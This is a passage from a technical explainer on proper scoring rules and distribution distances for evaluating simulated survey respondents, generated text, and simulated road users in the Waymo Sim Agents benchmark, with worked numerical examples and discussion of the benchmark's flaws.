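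4. Subtracting gives d(F, G) = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|.

Twice this quantity is the energy distance. In words, it compares how far the model's answers are from people's with how far the answers in each group are from one another. In the five-answer example, a narrow model's answer is 0.88 points from a person's on average, two of the narrow model's answers are 0.36 points apart, and two people's answers are 1.2 points apart. The divergence is 0.88 − 0.18 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is the gap between the narrow model's ranked probability score of 0.70 and the faithful model's 0.60. (Replacing the absolute differences with distances between lists of numbers gives the energy score, which covers several answers at once.)

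The same divergence also equals the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions, added up over the whole scale. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) calls it the integrated quadratic distance and recommends it for numerical data, partly because it is in the same units as the data, such as degrees or scale points.

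The CRPS divergence is not especially sensitive to spread, however. If people's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model whose center is off by half a point has a divergence of 0.070. A model with the right center but half the standard deviation has a divergence of 0.046. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen found the same tendency in the other score divergences they compared. A badly underdispersed model can therefore rank well on the CRPS, so the checks of spread from the earlier sections are still necessary.

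The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the opposite problem, since it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some people choose. Some researchers calculate it in the other direction, averaging over the model's answers. It then becomes infinite if the model sometimes gives an answer that nobody in the human sample gave, which can easily happen when that sample is small.

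### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Studies of language models often use distances that don't come from a scoring rule. One is total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities), which equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far each answer would have to move. For ordered answers one point apart, it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the cumulative probabilities, Σ |F_k − G_k|.

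| Model | Total variation | Wasserstein | Brier divergence | CRPS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Narrow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Modal | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

All four measures rank these models in the same order, but they differ on the two flawed models from the discussion of scores. The model that moves 10 percent of people from answer 1 to answer 5 has a total variation distance of 0.10 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.40. For the model that moves 20 percent from the middle to the neighboring answers, both distances are 0.20. Total variation suits answers without an order, such as religions, while Wasserstein distance or the CRPS divergence suits answers on a scale.

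Between two full distributions, total variation is a perfectly good distance. The trouble begins when researchers use it with one person's answer in place of the human distribution. The person's "distribution" then has probability 1 on answer y and 0 elsewhere, so

total variation = ½ × [(1 − f_y) + (total probability of the other answers)] = 1 − f_y

The other answers have a total probability of 1 − f_y, which is why the two halves combine. Averaged over people, this score is 1 minus the model's probability of agreeing with a random person: 0.74 for the faithful model, 0.80 for the uniform one, 0.64 for the narrow one and 0.60 for the modal one. Minimizing the score maximizes accuracy, so it is improper and favors the mode. The Wasserstein distance to one person's answer has a similar flaw, averaging 1.2 for the faithful model and 0.8 for the modal one.

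Asking a few people per question does not fix this. With four people per question, the faithful model's total variation distance from their answers averages 0.399. A model that gives the five answers 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent of the time is too narrow, yet it scores better, averaging 0.381. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found a similar problem with the Wasserstein distance when the truth was a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With one observation, always predicting the midpoint gives an average distance of 1/4, while the true distribution gives 1/3. In their simulations, predictions concentrated on a few evenly spaced values scored better than the true distribution with up to 25 observations. They conclude that the Wasserstein distance seems to encourage underdispersed models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest cumulative gap) had the same flaw with up to five observations.

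Total variation, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances become safe as the number of people per question grows. The divergence of a proper score is safe with any number, even one, because it ranks models in the same order as their average score does. The divergence between a model and a sample of people is the model's average score over those people minus the entropy of the sample, and that entropy doesn't depend on the model.

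### The noise floor

The noise floor in the earlier comparison of sampling methods came from drawing only 30 model answers, but a finite sample of people creates one too. Suppose 100 people answer the five-answer question. The share giving the middle answer has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.049, and the average size of a bell-curve error is about 0.8 times its standard error. Adding up these average errors for the five answers and halving the total gives

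noise floor ≈ 0.4 × (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.49 + 0.40 + 0.30) ÷ √100 ≈ 0.075

The numbers in parentheses are √(p(1 − p)) for each answer. Even a model with exactly the right distribution therefore has an average total variation distance of about 0.075 from the answers of the 100 people. Quadrupling the number of people halves this average distance, so it is 0.038 with 400 people and 0.15 with 25.

Sampling the model also adds noise, so for n people and m model answers, √(1/n + 1/m) replaces 1/√n. With 100 people and 30 model answers, the floor is about 0.16, most of which comes from sampling the model and would disappear with more model answers. In a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size. The weighted sample of 100 people described earlier had an effective size of 61, which would raise the floor here from 0.075 to 0.097.

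Subtracting the floor from the measured distance gives wrong answers for total variation. With 100 people, the uniform model's average distance rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and the narrow model's barely changes from 0.40, because random errors in either direction mostly cancel when a model's error on an answer is large. Subtracting 0.075 would therefore make both models look better than they are. Researchers should instead report the measured distance with the floor and the distance of a simple alternative such as the uniform model, for example "0.12, with a floor of 0.075 and 0.23 for the uniform model."

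Subtraction does work for divergences based on squares. The expected Brier divergence from a sample of n people exceeds the true divergence by the entropy divided by n, which is 0.74/100 = 0.0074 in this example. For the CRPS, the excess is 0.60/100 = 0.006. Researchers estimate the correction by calculating the entropy from the sample's shares and dividing by n − 1. Sampled model answers need a matching correction. The corrected divergence for a near-perfect model will sometimes be slightly negative on a single question. Researchers should keep those negative values when they average over questions, since setting them to zero would bias the average upward.

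The floor is an average, and a perfect model's distance varies around it from sample to sample. In the five-answer example, that distance has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for samples of 100 people, so a distance of 0.12 on one question is weak evidence against a model, but an average of 0.12 over 50 such questions with separate respondents would be strong evidence. For an exact test, a researcher can draw thousands of samples of 100 simulated people from the model's distribution and count how often a sample is at least as far from that distribution as the real sample is.

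Researchers sometimes estimate a floor by splitting the human sample at random and comparing the halves. With 100 people, this compares two groups of 50 and gives about 0.15, twice the floor for a model with known probabilities. If researchers used 0.15 as the floor for such a model, they would mistake real errors for sampling noise.

A second human dataset can provide a different kind of benchmark. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past weather, using the hottest day of each year from 1961 to 1990 at 154 locations across Europe. The reconstructions didn't fully agree. Three of the models were about as close to the reconstructions as the reconstructions were to each other, which the researchers considered the best result they could reasonably hope for. The distance between the results of two surveys that ask the same question would give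 a similar benchmark for simulated respondents, and it would include differences in wording and recruitment as well as sampling noise.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, researchers should score both on the same people and take the difference in scores for each person. With the Brier score, the narrow model does better than the faithful one by 0.40 for the 40% of people who give the middle answer, and worse by 0.60 for the other 60%. The average difference is 0.6 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.20 in favor of the faithful model, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across people. For 100 people, the standard error is 0.049, so the average difference is about four standard errors from zero. Testing each model on a separate group of 100 people would raise the standard error to 0.076.

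Weather forecasters use a version of this called the Diebold–Mariano test. It divides the average difference in scores by its standard error, adjusted because errors on consecutive days tend to be alike. In a survey, researchers can again resample whole people, recalculate the average difference each time, and report the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. To draw conclusions about questions outside the survey, they should resample the questions too. The interval will then be wide if a lead depends on three or four unusual questions.

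Resampling works less well for total variation distances than for average scores because it inflates the distances. Each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so a perfect model that is 0.075 from the real sample on average will be about 0.11 from the resampled ones.

Even with a large sample, a proper score can rank forecasters in the wrong order. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, five forecasters predicted 1,000 outcomes with 50-member ensembles, and one of the five used the true distribution. The CRPS ranked that forecaster third, while the log score gave the correct order. With a million outcomes, all the scores gave the correct order, although many of the differences were still too small to distinguish from chance. The two forecasters with better CRPS results than the true distribution had estimated their distributions from 300 past values per case,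 so they were already close to it. Distinguishing a good simulation of people from a slightly better one may likewise take more respondents than most surveys have.

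## Testing several answers, sequences and text together

A simulated person usually gives many answers, such as responses to a questionnaire or a series of moves in a game. A model can get the distribution of each answer right and still combine the answers in ways people rarely do.

Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions about unrelated issues.

| | Yes to both | No to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | Correlation |
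|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Loose model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Rigid model | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.8 |

In every row, half of the respondents say yes to each question, so both models pass any test that looks at one question at a time. But 40 percent of people give different answers to the two questions, compared with 10 percent of the rigid model's respondents. A campaign that used the rigid model to estimate how many voters support one policy and oppose the other would underestimate the number by a factor of four.

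Forecasters have the same problem with temperatures at neighboring places. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* showed in 2001 that the histogram for each variable can be flat even when the ensemble gets the relationships between variables wrong, and that histograms for combinations of variables can reveal the error.

Real models resemble the rigid one. Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers of two models, Qwen and Gemma, until the overall percentages on every question matched those of people. Opinions on unrelated issues were still correlated 1.54 times as strongly in Qwen's answers as in people's, and 2.43 times as strongly in Gemma's. A simple sampler that drew each answer independently from the percentages for the respondent's party produced correlations about half as strong as people's.

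The way researchers collect the answers affects these correlations. If a model answers each question in a separate conversation, its answers are independent for any given prompt, so any correlation must come from differences between personas. If it answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones. The human data must include each person's full set of answers, because published percentages for single questions don't show how answers correlate.

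### The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS to several answers by replacing the difference between two numbers with the distance between two lists of numbers:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the person's list of answers, and X and X′ are two independent lists from the model. To get the distance ‖X − y‖, square the difference on each question, add up the squares and take the square root. With m sampled lists, the formula becomes:

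energy score = (average distance from the samples to y) − (sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all i and j) ÷ (2m²)

Suppose a person's answers to two questions are (1, 1), and a model's three samples are (4, 1), (1, 5) and (4, 5). The samples are 3, 4 and 5 away from the person's answers, for an average of 4. The distances between the samples are also 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 24 when each pair counts in both directions. Dividing by 2m², which is 18 for m = 3 samples, gives a score of 4 − 24/18 = 2.67. As with the CRPS, the fair version divides by 2m(m − 1) instead, which gives 4 − 24/12 = 2.

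A seven-point question can contribute much more to the distance than a yes-or-no question. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore recommend first standardizing quantities measured on different scales, for instance with the means and standard deviations of the observations.

The energy score is strictly proper, so a wrong correlation always makes the expected score worse, but the effect can be small. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the expected score is 0.424 for a model that matches people perfectly and 0.450 for the rigid model, only 6 percent higher. The difference is small because the average squared distance between two lists of answers depends only on the separate questions, not on how the answers go together. The energy score is sensitive to the correlation only because it takes the square root of each squared distance before averaging. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen add that the score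 may distinguish models less well as the number of quantities grows.

### The variogram score

The variogram score looks directly at the gaps between a person's own answers. For each pair of questions i and j, it compares the size of the person's gap with the average size of the model's:

variogram score = Σ w_ij × (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²

The weights w_ij set how much each pair of questions counts. The power p is usually 0.5, which keeps a few large gaps from dominating the score. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) estimates the model's average gap by averaging over its sampled trajectories, and the same method works for sampled questionnaires.

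This score is more sensitive to wrong correlations because the gap between two answers depends strongly on how correlated they are. If two answers have the same mean, the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average squared gap between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts this average by three quarters.

With two yes-or-no questions, the variogram score is the Brier score for whether the person's two answers differ, if the pair is counted once. The next table adds an "agreeable" model, in which 60 percent say yes to both questions, 20 percent say yes only to the first, 20 percent say yes only to the second, and nobody says no to both.

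| Model | Expected energy score | Expected variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.424 | 0.24 |
| Loose | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| Rigid | 0.450 | 0.33 |
| Agreeable | 0.551 | 0.24 |

The variogram score is 38 percent higher for the rigid model than for the faithful one. But the agreeable model gets a perfect result, although 80 percent of its respondents say yes to each question instead of 50 percent, because the right share of them, 40 percent, give two different answers. The variogram score, although proper, is therefore not strictly proper.

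An error that changes a score by a larger percentage isn't necessarily easier to detect. If researchers score the faithful and rigid models on the same people, the difference between the two models' energy scores is exactly 0.29 times the difference between their variogram scores for every person. Both scores therefore need the same number of people, about 43, for the average difference to reach two standard errors. The energy score's weakness matters more when models have different faults. It penalizes the rigid model's inflated correlation about as much as it penalizes having 64 percent say yes to each question instead of 50 percent.

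The variogram score can have an advantage in more complicated settings. Alexander and Coulon (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, found that the variogram score with p = 0.5 distinguished forecasts better overall than the energy score or two other variogram scores in simulations based on historical commodity prices, currencies and interest rates. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found that the variogram score reacts more strongly to positive correlations than to negative ones, so reversing the scale of one survey question can change how sensitive the score is.

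Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores because they have complementary strengths. The energy score is better at detecting wrong averages and is less affected by small ensembles.

### Multivariate rank histograms

A rank histogram needs values that can be sorted, but completed questionnaires have no obvious order. Forecasters solve this problem with a pre-rank function, which turns each list of values into one number. A tester can apply the same function to a person's list of answers and to m lists sampled from the model, then rank the resulting numbers as in an ordinary rank histogram.

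A correct model produces a flat histogram whichever rule the researcher chooses, but the rule determines which errors are visible when the model is wrong.

In the two-question example, the rule could be to count the yes answers. People give exactly one yes 40 percent of the time, but the rigid model does so only 10 percent of the time. With exact probabilities and random tie-breaking, the two middle bars of a ten-bar histogram contain 23 percent of people each, and the other bars contain about 7 percent each. This dome shape means that the model's answers are too strongly correlated, whereas in a test of a single question it would indicate too much spread.

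Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compare four general rules. Two of them come from *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013).

| Rule | Number given to each list | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Average of its ranks on the separate questions | Errors in opposite directions on different questions |
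| Band depth | How close its ranks are to the middle, on average | The difference between bias and too little spread |
| Multivariate rank | How many lists are no higher than it on every question | Most errors when there are many questions |
| Minimum spanning tree | Length of the shortest network connecting the other lists | The difference between bias and too little spread |

Suppose a person's answer is the lowest of ten on one question and the highest of ten on another. Their average rank is 5.5, the middle of the range, so it doesn't show that they are an outlier. Band depth does, because it averages (m + 1 − rank) × (rank − 1) over the questions, and here that average is zero, the lowest possible value.

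Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen tested the rules on simulated series of ten values, with 50 members per ensemble. Neighboring values had a correlation of 0.72. When the forecasts' correlation was 0.51, the average-rank histogram was U-shaped, and when it was 0.82, the histogram was dome-shaped. The paper's labels for these two cases are swapped, according to its own formula. Separate histograms for each of the ten values would have been flat in both cases.

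The average-rank histogram had the same shapes when the correlations were right but each value had too little or too much spread. Researchers should therefore check each question separately first, to know which error a shape indicates. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) suggests choosing rules based on what the researcher wants to learn. For a simulated electorate, one rule might count conservative answers, and another how often a respondent departs from their party's usual position.

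### How tightly beliefs hang together

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) measured constraint in 28 language models. They had the models answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey as personas with demographic traits, and compared the answers with those of the survey's real respondents.

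They first estimated polychoric correlations, which treat each answer as a coarse reading of an underlying opinion that varies continuously. In the two-question example, the raw correlation of 0.2 among people corresponds to a polychoric correlation of 0.31. Barrie and Cerina then summarized all the correlations in two ways:

- The share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of answers that varies most between respondents. For two questions with a positive correlation ρ, the share is (1 + ρ)/2. Using the raw correlations, that is 60 percent for people and 90 percent for the rigid model.
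- Effective dependence, which uses the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls to 0 when some answer is an exact linear combination of the others. For two questions it is 1 − ρ², or 0.96 for people and 0.36 for the rigid model.

The personas had substantially more constraint than people did, meaning that their opinions were more closely related to one another. Accounting for demographic traits reduced constraint far more for the personas than for people, which indicates that demographics explain more of the relationship between a simulated person's opinions. Real people's opinions are related partly for reasons that a demographic profile leaves out.

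Barrie and Cerina also compared the models with people along the dimensions found in the human data. The models exaggerated the main dimension and lacked some of the secondary ones. If the main dimension ran from the political left to the political right, for example, a secondary one might separate people who are liberal on economic questions but conservative on social ones.

A model can also have roughly the right amount of correlation in the wrong places. *Probable but Not Valid* found an average correlation between questions of 0.22 among people, 0.28 for a group of systems it calls decision models, and 0.36 for a typical language model. But the decision models' correlations mostly followed one general direction, whereas people's answers were more strongly correlated within a topic than between topics. On a measure of whether questions group together as they should, where 1 is a perfect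 match, the decision models scored between 0.39 and 0.79 and the typical language model scored 0.82.

Random answers pull every correlation toward zero, so the remedies described earlier that mainly add noise can make an over-correlated model look better than it is. Bang and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same level of consistency over time. When people answered the survey a second time, they switched sides on 8 percent of questions. With these remedies, simulated people based on Qwen switched sides on 15 to 18 percent.

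Another test uses a classifier, a program trained to distinguish questionnaires completed by people from those completed by the model. If the model reproduces the joint distribution, no classifier can do better than chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* applied this test to 37 language models and a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Given one questionnaire from a person and one from a model, the classifier typically identified which was which 99 percent of the time.

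That result doesn't show which differences distinguished the models from people, or whether those differences matter. A simulated respondent's answers varied much less across the questionnaire than a real person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 instead of 1.19, which may be part of the explanation. On the paper's overall measure of similarity to people, the best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which combines the answer distribution for each question with the correlations between questions, scored 0.82 without using a language model. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

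### Distances between texts

Written answers have no natural order, and two people rarely write exactly the same sentence. If every text is unique, the total variation distance between a human sample and a model sample is 1, even for a perfect model. Researchers therefore need a measure of how similar two texts are.

A kernel is a function k that gives a similarity to each pair of texts. With a suitable kernel, researchers can compare the model's texts X and X′ with people's texts Y and Y′:

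squared kernel distance = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 × E k(X, Y)

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero when texts from different samples are, on average, as similar as texts from the same sample. If the kernel is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, it equals the Brier divergence. If the kernel is minus the distance between two lists of numbers, it equals the energy distance.

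Researchers use an embedding model to convert each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and can then apply the energy score or a kernel to the vectors. The model usually places similar texts close together.

The similarity measure determines what counts as a match. Suppose people writing about a planned road split evenly among four kinds of response: formal support, casual support, formal opposition and casual opposition. Assume each kind has one standard wording. A "one-opinion" model always supports the road, but is formal and casual equally often. A "one-style" model is always formal, but supports and opposes the road equally often.

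| What makes two texts similar | One-opinion model | One-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same opinion | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same style | 0 | 0.50 |

The numbers are squared kernel distances from the human texts. For a simulated opinion survey, only the second row matters, and the one-opinion model fails completely. An embedding that responds mainly to style or topic could still give that model a good score. Before using an embedding, researchers should check that it places texts with opposite opinions farther apart than texts that express the same opinion differently.

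A language model chooses among near-synonyms at almost every step, so its wording can vary a great deal while the meaning stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to express each opinion. Answers from a model that always supports the road have an entropy of log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Answers from people evenly divided between supporting and opposing it have about 11 bits. The model never expresses one of the two opinions, but its entropy is only 9 percent lower. Measures of varied wording can therefore miss a collapse in opinions. This problem also complicates comparisons of text diversity across training stages.

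*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy score to train a language model that predicts vectors, each representing a chunk of several tokens. The score rewards the model for producing vectors that are close to the real one but differ from each other. A decoder can recover over 99.9 percent of the tokens from these vectors, so they preserve the exact wording as well as the meaning. Most embeddings discard some information, and the energy score can't detect errors in what they discard, even though it is strictly proper for the vectors themselves.

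Shao and colleagues also estimate a Brier score for text from samples alone. This is possible because the score depends only on Σ f_k², the probability that two samples from the model are identical, and f_y, the probability that a sample equals the human text. Exact matches between long texts are so rare that the estimate would almost always be uninformative, so the score is better suited to short texts.

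Kernel distances also have a noise floor. To estimate it, researchers can mix the human and model texts, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. When texts come from many different prompts, researchers should shuffle them within each prompt.

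### Scoring stories by readers' responses

Researchers can measure something that readers experience, such as suspense, instead of comparing texts directly. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) divided stories and stand-up comedy routines into segments. GPT-5.4-mini rated the suspense or humor at each point from 0 to 100, so every text became a curve. The models received the opening of a human-written text and wrote ten continuations.

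Li and colleagues used two forecasting scores. The fair CRPS compares the ten ratings at each point with the rating of the one real continuation, just as forecasters compare a weather ensemble with one observation. The energy distance compares all the generated curves with all the human ones, so it tests the shape of whole curves but pools different stories together. The table gives the results for comedy written by Qwen3.5-27B and coherence ratings from another language model.

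| Version | CRPS | Energy distance | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11.50 | 5.41 | 3.68 |
| Fine-tuned on comedy transcripts | 11.08 | 19.95 | 2.59 |
| Steered | 8.81 | 0.67 | 3.59 |

Fine-tuning slightly improved the CRPS but made the energy distance almost four times as large. Scoring each point separately would have missed this. However, part of the increase may come from how Li and colleagues handled texts of different lengths. They extended every curve to 12 points by repeating its last value, so the final rating of a six-segment routine fills seven of the 12 points. An error in the final rating therefore counts far more than one in the middle.

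In the steered version, a separate model predicts how readers should respond to the next segment. Qwen then writes six candidates, and the system chooses the one whose rating is closest to the prediction. The same GPT-5.4-mini ratings guide this choice and determine the final scores, which gives the steered version an advantage. Choosing among six candidates without giving Qwen the predicted response already reduced the CRPS from 11.50 to 9.21.

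The paper's main measure scores only the closest of the ten continuations, so a model can score better by varying its continuations more than people would. The CRPS, by contrast, penalizes excessive spread.

The ratings are also an imperfect substitute for real readers. In a separate test, people chose which of two continuations was closer to the human one. When GPT-5.4-mini rated the two more than 20 points apart, its choice matched the majority's 82 percent of the time for suspense and 72 percent for humor. Differences of less than 10 points were hard to detect in people's responses. People also rated continuations of eight suspense and eight humor openings. The steered version was closer to the human original than the unmodified model was for humor but farther from it for suspense, and both differences could be due to chance.

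The fine-tuned model best matched the rise and fall of suspense in human stories on both forecasting scores, with a CRPS of 7.78 and an energy distance of 0.32. (The bootstrap interval for that distance, 0.34 to 1.06, excludes the estimate itself, probably because resampling inflates distances.) But the fine-tuned model's stories were rated less coherent, at 3.34 compared with 3.90 for the unmodified model.

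## Scoring simulated road users against recorded traffic

Tests of simulated road users are closer to weather forecasting than other tests of simulated people, because each traffic scene has only one recorded future. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, mentioned earlier, is a widely used example.

### How the challenge works

Montali and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. The simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement, sampled ten times a second, for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene.
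2. It simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times. Each simulated future, or rollout, has to move up to 128 road users step by step, with each one able to respond to the others.
3. Software calculates nine features of each road user's behavior. Four describe its motion (speed, acceleration and the same two for turning), three its interactions (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether it collides) and two its position on the map (distance to the road edge and whether it leaves the road).
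4. For each road user and feature, the software makes a histogram of the simulated values. It pools all 32 rollouts and all 80 time steps, which gives 2,560 values. Collisions and road departures count at most once per rollout.
5. The software finds the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin as each recorded value. This share is the likelihood of the recorded value.
6. It averages the likelihoods over time, then over features and scenes, with extra weight on collisions and road departures.

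Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the number of bins as 20 and write the average within a scene as a geometric mean:

feature score = exp(average of ln p)

Here p is the likelihood of one recorded value. If a car's recorded speed falls in a bin with likelihood 0.4 half the time and 0.1 the other half, its speed score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the current version, which adds a tenth feature (whether a vehicle runs a red light) and calculates time to collision only for vehicles.

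### Almost a log score

The log score is −ln(p), so the feature score is e raised to the negative of the average log score. Within one scene, the two scores rank simulators identically. But the challenge takes this exponential for each scene before averaging over scenes, which can change the ranking.

Suppose each scene has one road user, who unpredictably leaves the road in 10 percent of scenes. A faithful simulator gives this event a probability of 10 percent, so its average likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A simulator in which nobody ever leaves the road scores about 0.90. Guessing accuracy favors the modal model because of the same flaw. The problem shrinks when scenes contain more road users, because the geometric mean penalizes each missed event heavily. With ten independent road users per scene, the faithful simulator scores about 0.74 and the other simulator about 0.64.

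The second simulator avoids a score of zero in scenes with a departure only because the software adds 0.1 to the count in every bin. An event that happens in none of the 32 rollouts then has a likelihood of 0.1/32.2, or 0.3 percent. Adding 0.1 is reasonable for a small sample, but it hides the difference between a simulator that never produces an event and one that produces it very rarely. The software also doesn't smooth across neighboring bins, and Cornelisse found in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (2025) that a small change in a recorded value could make its likelihood jump.

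### What the histograms leave out

Pooling over time discards the order of events. Suppose a recorded car waits for 4 seconds and then drives at 10 meters per second for 4 seconds (ignoring the time it takes to speed up). Even an exact copy of the recording has only half its values in each of the two speed bins, so its speed score is 0.5. A car that drives first and then waits gets the same score. Montali and colleagues chose this design so that simulated drivers wouldn't have to brake at exactly the recorded moment.

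As a result, 32 exact copies of the real future scored only 0.722 in the 2023 version. Montali and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit. A faithful simulator should score lower, because it also has to include other things the drivers might have done. Nobody knows how much lower, because that depends on the true distribution, which nobody observes.

Pooling also makes it hard to distinguish differences between drivers from changes during a single drive. At a crossing, for example, half of drivers might wait for the full 8 seconds while the other half drive through at a steady speed. If every simulated driver instead waits for 4 seconds and drives at that speed for 4, the speed histogram is the same, and the acceleration histogram differs in only a few values.

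For the same reason, a simulator with no variety can score fairly well. One baseline in the 2023 challenge repeated its most likely future 32 times and scored 0.575, ahead of two entries with varied rollouts that scored 0.531 and 0.533. Variety did help when the rest of the system stayed the same. Another version of that baseline made new plans more often, which worsened its driving, but sampling different futures raised its score from 0.338 to 0.421.

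Scoring each feature and road user separately misses the relationships between them, as testing one survey question at a time does. When two drivers meet at a gap wide enough for one car, one usually goes and the other waits. If a simulator chooses each driver's action by a separate coin toss, both wait a quarter of the time and both go another quarter, yet each driver's speed histogram is still correct. The collision and distance features can detect cases where both go, but they are much less sensitive to cases where both wait.

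The challenge also doesn't test how simulated drivers respond to a new self-driving car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks simulate the self-driving car together with the surrounding traffic and check that the scene stays close to the recording. Developers need to know how the other drivers react when the car departs from the recording.

### The error of the best rollout

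An older measure is the average distance, in meters, between a road user's simulated and recorded positions. Because a simulator can't predict which of several reasonable futures will happen, researchers often calculate this error for every rollout and keep only the smallest. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the Waymo benchmark still reports this best-of-32 error as a measure of accuracy, alongside its realism score.

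The best-of-32 error ignores how often a simulator produces each future. Suppose half of drivers at a junction turn left and half go straight. One simulator turns left in 16 of its 32 rollouts, and another in only one. If both simulate each path perfectly, both have an error of zero whichever way the real driver goes. Their average log scores differ, at 0.69 for the first simulator and 1.75 for the second (lower is better).

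The best-of-several error even favors simulators with too much spread. For a single quantity, such as how far a car travels, the expected distance from the real value to the nearest of n rollouts is about 1/(2nf), where f is the simulator's probability density at the real value. The average of this distance over real outcomes is smallest when f is proportional to the square root of the true density. If the true distribution is a bell curve, the simulator with the lowest error has a standard deviation 41 percent too large.

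Averaging the error over all the rollouts penalizes varied rollouts, since every rollout that differs from the recording adds to the error. The winning system in 2023 had an average error of 3.86 meters and a best-of-32 error of 1.67 meters. The baseline that repeated one future 32 times scored 2.50 meters on both measures because its rollouts were identical.

### Current scores

Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand ranks the system SMART-R1 first, with a score of 0.7858, in its list *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*. The next two systems are within 0.001 of it, and all 14 on the list score at least 0.769. Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* page lists a higher result, 0.7865.

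These scores are higher than the 0.722 that perfect copies scored in 2023, but the metric has changed since then. A simulator that keeps everyone moving at their last recorded speed and direction scored 0.287 in 2023. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.399 for it on the 2025 version of the metric. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

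Some developers now train directly on the metric, so its flaws matter more. Ahmadi and colleagues reward each rollout according to how much the score of the whole set would fall without it. A rollout can earn a reward for showing something that the other 31 leave out. But the method also rewards anything else that raises the score, including reproducing errors in the recordings.

### Realism and safety

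In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users. A policy earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers also trained a regularized version, penalizing it for differing from a second policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. They compared both versions with SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, equivalent to 52 days of driving.

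| Policy | Realism score | Collisions when it controls everyone | At-fault collisions among recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, unregularized | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play, regularized | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| SMART | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |

SMART had the highest realism score but collided most often when it controlled every road user. The last column shows tests in which the policy drove one car while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Unregularized self-play caused the most collisions in those tests. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the self-play policies received each road user's recorded final position as its destination. SMART's off-road rate was 53.5 percent when it controlled every road user but 1.1 percent among recorded traffic, so its results in the first test may partly reflect how it treats road users other than cars.

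Regularization improved both realism and safety, so the two don't always conflict. Without it, the policy rushed, finishing in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularized policy. Its collisions were also more severe. About 23 percent of the ones it caused changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 percent with regularization. More human data didn't raise the realism score above 0.725.

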